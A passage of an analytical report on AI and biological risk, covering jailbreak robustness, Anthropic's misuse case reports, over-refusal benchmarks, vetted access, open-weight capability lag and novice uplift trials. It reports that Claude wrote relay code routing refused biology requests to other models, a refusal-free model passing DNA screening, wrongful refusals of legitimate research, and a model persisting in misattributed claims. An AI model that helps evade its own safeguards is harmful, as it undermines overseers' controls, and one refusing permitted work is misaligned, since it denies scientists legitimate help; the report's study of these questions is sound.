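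Determined users keep trying after a refusal. By October 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An expert who can jailbreak a hosted model this way has little need of an uncensored one, except to avoid leaving a record.

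But the effort required had grown. An expert used a public trick to break one system's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break would stop most people who act on impulse, but they are unlikely to stop a well-staffed laboratory.

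Few systems were this well protected. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent ones, and safeguards were easier to bypass on most subjects outside biology. Open-weight models were broken very quickly, but so were hosted models with weaker safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, so the institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a company invests in them.

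These results are more than a year old, and some companies have since strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its own staff and outside testers had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. But novices in a study of biology tasks had little difficulty with safeguards, so the best-defended systems are not typical of what ordinary users encounter.

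UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay dangerous capabilities becoming cheap and widely available, which gives defenders a chance to prepare. SecureBio estimates that the best hosted models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, which would make that delay short.

### What a host can see over time

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the best public evidence of what monitoring adds to refusals. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

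The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, and the application suggested the researchers were civilians. But it also indicated that the work would be done at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

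The investigators found a platform behind the request. It served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and sent their traffic through the United States. Its developers had noticed that customers disliked refusals, so they built a system that passed sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was sending biology prompts to more permissive models. Claude had written most of the code for this after the developers described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

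The investigation revealed who else was using the platform and how the platform avoided Anthropic's controls. A refusal alone would have shown only that one person wanted help with one application. The investigation also suggests that if the platform replaced the competitor's model with a local one, Claude could still write the code and edit the papers, but no company would see the sensitive requests.

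In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design, and counts this as a success for its safeguards. The safeguards did work within Anthropic's own service, but the researcher could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, and the best of those are probably more capable than Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5.

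Classifiers did little in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That instruction might have looked innocent by itself, but it stood out alongside the rest of the work. The classifier mostly let this research through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

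The report is Anthropic's account of its own performance, and outsiders cannot check it without the names and records. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it does not say how many it missed. Its conclusion that hosts need to retain data and verify users also supports policies it already wants customers to accept. But some embarrassing details, such as Claude's help with the code that got around its own refusals, make the report more believable.

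The cases involve trained scientists, most with institutional support. They provide little evidence about lone amateurs, who have no laboratory or grant application that could expose the project. Monitoring also flags many innocent people. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Private users who value confidentiality have reason to dislike such searches, even if the searches sometimes find something important.

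### Scientists who get refused

BioTIER suggests that wrongful refusals are uncommon for ordinary questions. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The strictest models answered fewer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%, and other strict Claude models at 86% to 89%. Their wrongful refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as biosafety. Someone who works on infectious disease might therefore run into them every day, while a student revising genetics rarely would.

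LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports much worse results for professional work. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks. The tests used 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. The systems refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

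Filters outside the model caused most of these refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only another 4%. LatchBio thinks the filters were reacting to terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", which appeared in the legitimate tasks but had been deliberately kept out of the hazardous ones. A careful wrongdoer would avoid them too. A filter like this hinders honest scientists most, because they have no reason to disguise their work.

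The two benchmarks' results differ partly because BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally short and conceptual, whereas LatchBio used whole tasks from real research. Some of that research might well belong in BioTIER's middle tier, where refusing an unverified user counts as correct. LatchBio has a commercial interest in fewer refusals, but its results are still a better guide to what working biologists experience than those from BioTIER's harmless tier.

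Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which helped build LatchBio's benchmark, described his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Neither source suggests that the problem is limited to careless questions.

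A model that refuses more is not always safer. Stephen Turner summarises RefusalBench, a study by a company that sells AI tools for biology. RefusalBench compared 19 models on matched prompts that differed only in biological risk. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless prompts, up from 33% for the previous version, but was no better at catching the risky ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished the risk levels best, although six models refused more often. The company's commercial interest is a reason for some caution, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in BioTIER also suggest that a model can become safer without becoming less useful.

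Anthropic has since made Fable's biology classifier more precise, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed in August 2026 that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development work. Researchers in these fields still get answers from Opus models. Losing access to the most capable model hurts them less than an outright refusal would, but it gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

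### Access for people the company has checked

The companies' main answer to these complaints is vetted access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for approved users in two programmes, one for life scientists and one for cybersecurity. Approved scientists can use Mythos for professional research and development, with all its other safeguards in place. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites researchers and security teams to apply for the newest version on similar terms.

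OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety, their security and what they intend to do. In May 2026, it extended access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, to vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

Scientists who qualify for these schemes have much less reason to use an uncensored local model. They get a more capable model than any they could download, with fewer refusals, and the host can still investigate if something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that such schemes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends.

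Vetting cannot reliably determine that either. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, impostors may get through, and institutions differ in how well they supervise research. The bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's own cases worked in what the company calls "a credible institutional context", so a check on affiliation alone might have approved the work. Vetting therefore works best together with logs, which show what people do once they have access.

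Many legitimate users would not get access. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it limited access to a set of US organisations, although it planned to expand. OpenAI's scheme requires a service agreement with an institution. A retired toxicologist, a novelist or a scientist at a small laboratory abroad may have a good reason to ask a hazard question but no institution to vouch for them. Some could use a more permissive hosted model or an unaltered local one, since most models in BioTIER answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

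Vetted access also doesn't help people who run models on their own computers for privacy. To qualify, they have to give the host more information about themselves than an ordinary user does. Anthropic's plan to let large customers keep their own records may satisfy a hospital or a drug company, but a therapist working alone would still have to send patients' notes to someone else's computer.

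## What open models know about dangerous biology, and what a home computer can run

When a hosted model refuses a dangerous question, the refusal protects people only if no local model would answer just as well. People who debate this often conflate the best open-weight model, the best one a home computer can run, and the uncensored version of either. The best open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones, but they are far too big for a home computer. Models that fit on one are weaker, apparently most of all in specialist biology. A copy that someone has compressed or stripped of its refusals may not perform as well as the original did in tests.

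### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones in capability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its October 2025 analysis, which went back to January 2023, found an average lag of three months. The lag may have grown slightly, but five months of data are weak evidence of a trend.

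Epoch measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and finds the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on the scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, and the plausible ranges for these two models overlap. Epoch therefore recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these comparisons.

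That rule favors open-weight models, since a model can lose 94 of 100 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months is therefore a better estimate of the likely lag, and four months is closer to the shortest plausible one. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

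Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading companies do not always release their most capable models. This second reason matters more to defenders than to someone choosing between ChatGPT and a local model, who cannot use an unreleased model anyway. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can warn defenders earlier than the public lag suggests.

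Epoch's analysis ended before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, a commentary written before the weights were out, guessed that K3 had cut the lag from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The lag also differs between subjects, so a general average is only a rough guide to biology. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives six to seven months for cyberattack skills and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

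### What the biology tests ask

The best-known test of dangerous biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It tests whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments, including problems that people usually learn to solve through lab work. The questions cover methods that could be used for both research and weapons, but leave out openly hazardous material. In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so guessing earns very little.

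According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, even expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

SecureBio has since added three text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine molecular biology methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology poses research problems that only a handful of specialists could solve, and a grader checks each written answer against a list of required points and errors to avoid.

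In 2026, Reflection ran the text questions from all four tests on its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the hosted GPT-5.5 in April. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers OpenAI's next flagship, which selected organisations received in June.

| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 (hosted) | GPT-5.6 Sol (hosted) |
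|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 64.7% | – |
| World-class biology | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% | about 68% |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little. GPT-5.5 answered the full virology test, including questions with images, while the open-weight models and the experts in the first row had only text. Reflection also used its own panel of AI graders for the written answers.

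Even so, the best open-weight models are roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol in virology and molecular biology. The similar scores probably reflect similar ability, because SecureBio does not publish the test questions openly and developers cannot easily tune their models to them. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly ahead only in world-class biology, by 20 points. OpenAI has released newer models since, so today's gap may be wider.

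Every open-weight model Reflection tested also beat the experts on human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. SecureBio, which now publishes its results for nine companies' models on a dashboard, reports that leading models have passed its human experts and are still improving. But the tests only measure how well models and experts answer questions about experiments, and the experts can also carry them out.

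Some newer tests require a model to complete a task on a computer. In one, the model must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could reassemble. Eleven of the thirteen open-weight models did this at least once for all ten sequences in the test. In another, the model tries to get a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Kimi K3 had the highest average score among the open-weight models, at 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals found a known way past one commercial screening program in most attempts, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. Nobody ordered any DNA in these tests, so they don't show whether the designs would have worked in a laboratory.

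### Reading the scores

Scores of 60% on one test and 48% on another cannot be compared directly, because some questions are much harder than others. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Questions that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, provide no information about which model is better.

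Ellison and colleagues found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Some difficult tasks still separate stronger models from weaker ones, and recent progress has been concentrated on those tasks. Researchers believe they are relevant to real-world risk.

This makes the 20-point gap in world-class biology more interesting than the near-ties elsewhere. Only one point separates the top five open-weight models on the human pathogen test, so it can hardly show which of them is the most dangerous. But whether the hard questions matter most depends on the user. An expert trying to improve a pathogen might need rare knowledge, which hosted models are still better able to provide. A beginner is more likely to get stuck on routine laboratory work, where the best open-weight models have largely caught up with hosted ones.

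No benchmark can measure how much a model raises a person's chance of success. SecureBio, which writes many of these tests, acknowledged in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question. Companies still rely heavily on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the companies' published safety documents and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch defends their use because no other kind of evaluation is as easy to compare across companies and over time.

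Long conversations can reveal weaknesses that a benchmark misses. SecureBio's scientists spent about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found the model's reasoning impressive, but it sometimes attributed claims to papers that did not support them. When questioned further, it repeated the false conclusion until the tester pointed out the error. A beginner, unlike an experienced virologist, would probably have believed the false conclusion.

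### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Tests of a released model can also miss what it could do after someone modifies it. Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had typically estimated the danger by reporting how often the finished model refused unsafe prompts, even though anyone could remove those refusals. OpenAI instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could, a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train a published model further but could not create one from scratch.

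The researchers made three versions of the larger gpt-oss model: one that almost never refused, one trained for biology with a web browser, and one trained to solve hacking puzzles. The biology tests covered planning an attack, tacit knowledge, and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of o3 without refusals.

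The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It scored higher than human experts on written questions about planning an attack, but did worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI relied on these results when it concluded that even an altered gpt-oss stayed below its High threshold.

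Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement in biology to removing its refusals and giving it a browser. The released model scored zero on the questions about planning an attack because it refused them all. An ordinary uncensored copy connected to a search engine may therefore offer much of what the hypothetical attacker would get for millions of dollars.

The study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment. The worst versions of those models may have been stronger than their scores suggest. But the researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they accept that a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

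Later models have passed gpt-oss by a wide margin. On Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3, while Kimi K2.6 had reached 151.6 by April 2026. In biology, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss 40.7% in virology, 48.1% on human pathogens and 47.4% in molecular biology. The best open-weight models in Reflection's tests scored 12 to 16 percentage points higher, though at least the virology test used a slightly different set of questions.

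Several downloadable models therefore now appear to know more biology than o3, the hosted model in OpenAI's comparison. Shortly before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as having crossed its High threshold in biology. It is quite possible that some of today's open-weight models would cross that threshold too, and the finding about gpt-oss is not evidence against this.

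### Why Reflection rated Beam "Limited"

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, as it did for chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Under the company's rules, this rating means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

Beam could earn this rating despite its high scores because Reflection compared it with similar models. Beam came first on the human pathogen test, tied for third in virology, and came eighth on the other two tests. Its 61% on human pathogens is almost twice the experts' score, but GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 60.7%. Reflection also considered an outside evaluation and a small trial in which beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3.

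"Limited" is a reasonable description of Beam's marginal risk, but it does not mean that Beam knows little about dangerous biology or that an uncensored copy would be harmless.

Reflection's scores are for Beam with its refusals in place. They made little difference in world-class biology, where Beam refused 4.9% of the time and leaving out the refused questions raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. Beam refused openly dangerous requests much more often, declining 64.6% of the restricted prompts in BioTIER, close to the 66% that SecureBio found for the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who removed Beam's refusals would get answers to many questions that the original declines.

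Few other open-weight models refuse as many of the restricted prompts. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and gpt-oss 61.3%, but the remaining ten models refused 35.9% or less. An uncensored Beam would therefore add little to what people can already get from other models. These percentages depend partly on the test set-up. SecureBio's own run of BioTIER, which used different judges, had found that gpt-oss refused only 47.1%.

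### What fits on a home computer

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per weight, the file would be about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of these cards to hold K3. K3 does less calculation by using only some of its weights to produce each word, but the computer still needs access to all of them.

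An attacker with money can avoid this limit by renting servers. The rental company would have a record of the account and payment but would not normally read the questions. The size of the best models is therefore an obstacle mainly for people with little money or technical skill, and for anyone who wants to leave no trace.

The models a home computer can run are improving quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. A copy of its analysis on the Longterm Wiki gives the lag as 6 to 12 months for models run on an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch warned that the true lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

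A more recent score fits that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted form of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. A model of this size fits on one gaming card when compressed. o3 had scored 147.3 the previous April, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind the leading models. It scored higher than the larger gpt-oss model, which is more than three times its size and came out less than seven months earlier, but the margins of error overlap, so it may only have matched that model.

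Home-sized models seem to be further behind in biology. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion weights, and Meta tested it on three of SecureBio's benchmarks:

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.0% | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% | 48.1% |
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% | 47.4% |

A model that one person can run privately on a gaming computer can thus answer practical laboratory questions about as well as a specialist. This weakens any claim that home models have too little knowledge to be a concern. Still, the best open-weight models score about twice as high, and o3 had done far better in virology more than a year before Meta published these results. The result is also limited evidence about home-sized models in general, because it comes from a single model that Meta designed for programming. A general model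 of the same size might do better.

Small models may also struggle more with biology than with reasoning puzzles because they have less room to store obscure facts. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world. A web browser can supply some of the missing facts, as it did for gpt-oss, but it sends the model's queries to a search engine, so the user gives up some of the privacy that made a local model attractive.

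If the lag for home computers stays at 6 to 12 months, a gaming card will be able to run a model with the general ability of GPT-5.6 Sol by about mid-2027. Matching its specialist biology would probably take longer. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What people lose when they alter a model

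People usually compress a model to fit it on a home computer, rounding each weight so that it takes up less memory. A model with 35 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 17.5 gigabytes at half a byte. Mild rounding usually does little harm, but extreme rounding can make a model much worse. The loss also depends on the model, the method and the task. A compressed model might keep its general reasoning but lose some of the rarer facts that dangerous biology requires, so a good score on a general test would not show that it still had those facts.

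The way someone runs a model can affect its accuracy, even on professional servers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has launched an index of these differences under the heading "Same Model, Different Accuracy". The high biology scores for models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 therefore probably overstate the abilities of any version compressed to fit much smaller hardware.

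Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it less accurate. Wallace and colleagues got gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero while keeping its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. However, they were specialists at OpenAI using the company's own training system. Amateurs who publish uncensored copies may be less careful, and they can mistake a model that has stopped refusing for a success even if its answers have become worse.

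Even unaltered open-weight models make many mistakes. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly. On 51% of the rest (its hallucination rate), it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so it was wrong on about 28% of all the questions. Its predecessor, K2.6, answered fewer questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate of 39%.

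Removing a model's refusals might make this problem worse by also making the model less likely to say that it doesn't know. OpenAI's results don't rule this out, because a model's benchmark score can stay the same even if it more often gives a wrong answer where it used to express uncertainty. The hospital toxicologist could check a doubtful answer against her training and with her colleagues. Someone trying to make a poison or grow a virus for the first time would have much more trouble telling which answers to trust.

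## Whether a model helps novices in biology: studies with people

Benchmarks cannot measure how much a model helps a person, so researchers have run trials in which some people use a model and others have only the internet. In most of these trials, participants produce a written answer or a plan. In the one large laboratory trial, beginners with models did little better than beginners without them. Newer models might help more, because bad advice caused many of the failures.

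### Early trials of attack planning

In the first trials, people planned biological attacks on paper. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Its 2024 report found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give the p-value as 0.64. This means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The teams used ordinary versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial is weak evidence about uncensored ones.

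OpenAI's 2024 trial reduced that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students took part. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists had the larger gain, yet most later trials have studied beginners.

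Anthropic ran a small trial in 2025 with Claude's safeguards removed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the accountancy firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) calls the gain from using Claude "notable" and reports that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. In such small groups, one or two unusually good planners can shift the average. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it compared, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.AI), which all publish open-weight models.

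In all these trials, graders had to estimate whether a plan would work, since nobody could try it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site had beginners do real laboratory work, in a study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

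The trial ran for 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The virus was safe and could not reproduce by itself, and scientists generally consider it easier to make than influenza. The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Together, these tasks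 resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
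| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79.

In this trial, 4 of the 77 people with models finished, compared with 5 of the 76 without, a rate about a fifth lower. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the ratio would have been (5 ÷ 77) ÷ (4 ÷ 76) = 1.23, and models would have seemed to help.

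A standard formula shows how much room this leaves for luck. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of successes, and only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% range of 0.22 to 2.83 for the ratio. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got 0.24 to 2.62. The result therefore fits anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the simple formula would give a range of about 0.53 to 1.18.

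The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, but far fewer did. At the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect, but it can't distinguish modest help from none.

Experts had also expected more people to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of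 a disastrous human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for such a surprising result, and 39 of the 65 people who answered both surveys did not lower their estimates.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Models seem to have helped most with cell culture, where the difference in success rates was 13.5 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a larger and statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. However, the researchers compared several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance.

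Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that it helps at all. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had chosen in advance. It is still the best single estimate from the trial, because it uses far more of the data than the earlier result, which rests on nine successes.

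The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group in which more people get started will tend to stay ahead. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Models probably helped people begin, but an eight-week trial can't show whether a better start would lead to more finished work over a longer period.

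### Where the beginners went wrong

Participants could easily use the models to get step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who used models came to think less of them, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

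Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for DNA assembly, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, or 21% of the 56, which at first suggested that most people knew what to do but lacked the hands-on skill to do it.

In a project for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 people used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and the other 31 would have failed however skilled they were. The same 12 successes are 41% of those 29.

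If a better model had corrected those 31 plans, and those people had then done as well in the lab as the 29 with workable plans, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who got workable plans from an unreliable model may have been more capable to begin with. Even so, much of what looked like a lack of practical skill could have been a lack of good advice, and newer models give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

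### What the trial means for uncensored models

The models in the trial ran without classifiers, which makes the trial unusually relevant to models without safeguards. Hong and colleagues do not mention removing the models' refusal training, but the tasks were ordinary biology with safe materials, so there was little to refuse. The trial measured how much a beginner gains from a model that answers their questions, but it could not measure how much danger someone adds by removing a model's refusals, because an unaltered model would have answered most of the same questions.

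The participants used hosted models from mid-2025. Given how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, the best of them probably reached the same general ability around the end of that year. Models that fit on a home computer have probably come close during 2026, though they are weaker in specialist biology. A person using an uncensored model at home today may therefore get roughly as good help as the participants did, including some of the same bad advice.

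The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker might face none of these limits. Both groups worked under the same conditions, so it is difficult to tell whether those conditions made the models' contribution look larger or smaller.

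Some participants also used the models poorly. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. There is only weak evidence that practised users would have done better, because people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably more successful at cell culture.

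### Much larger gains on written tests

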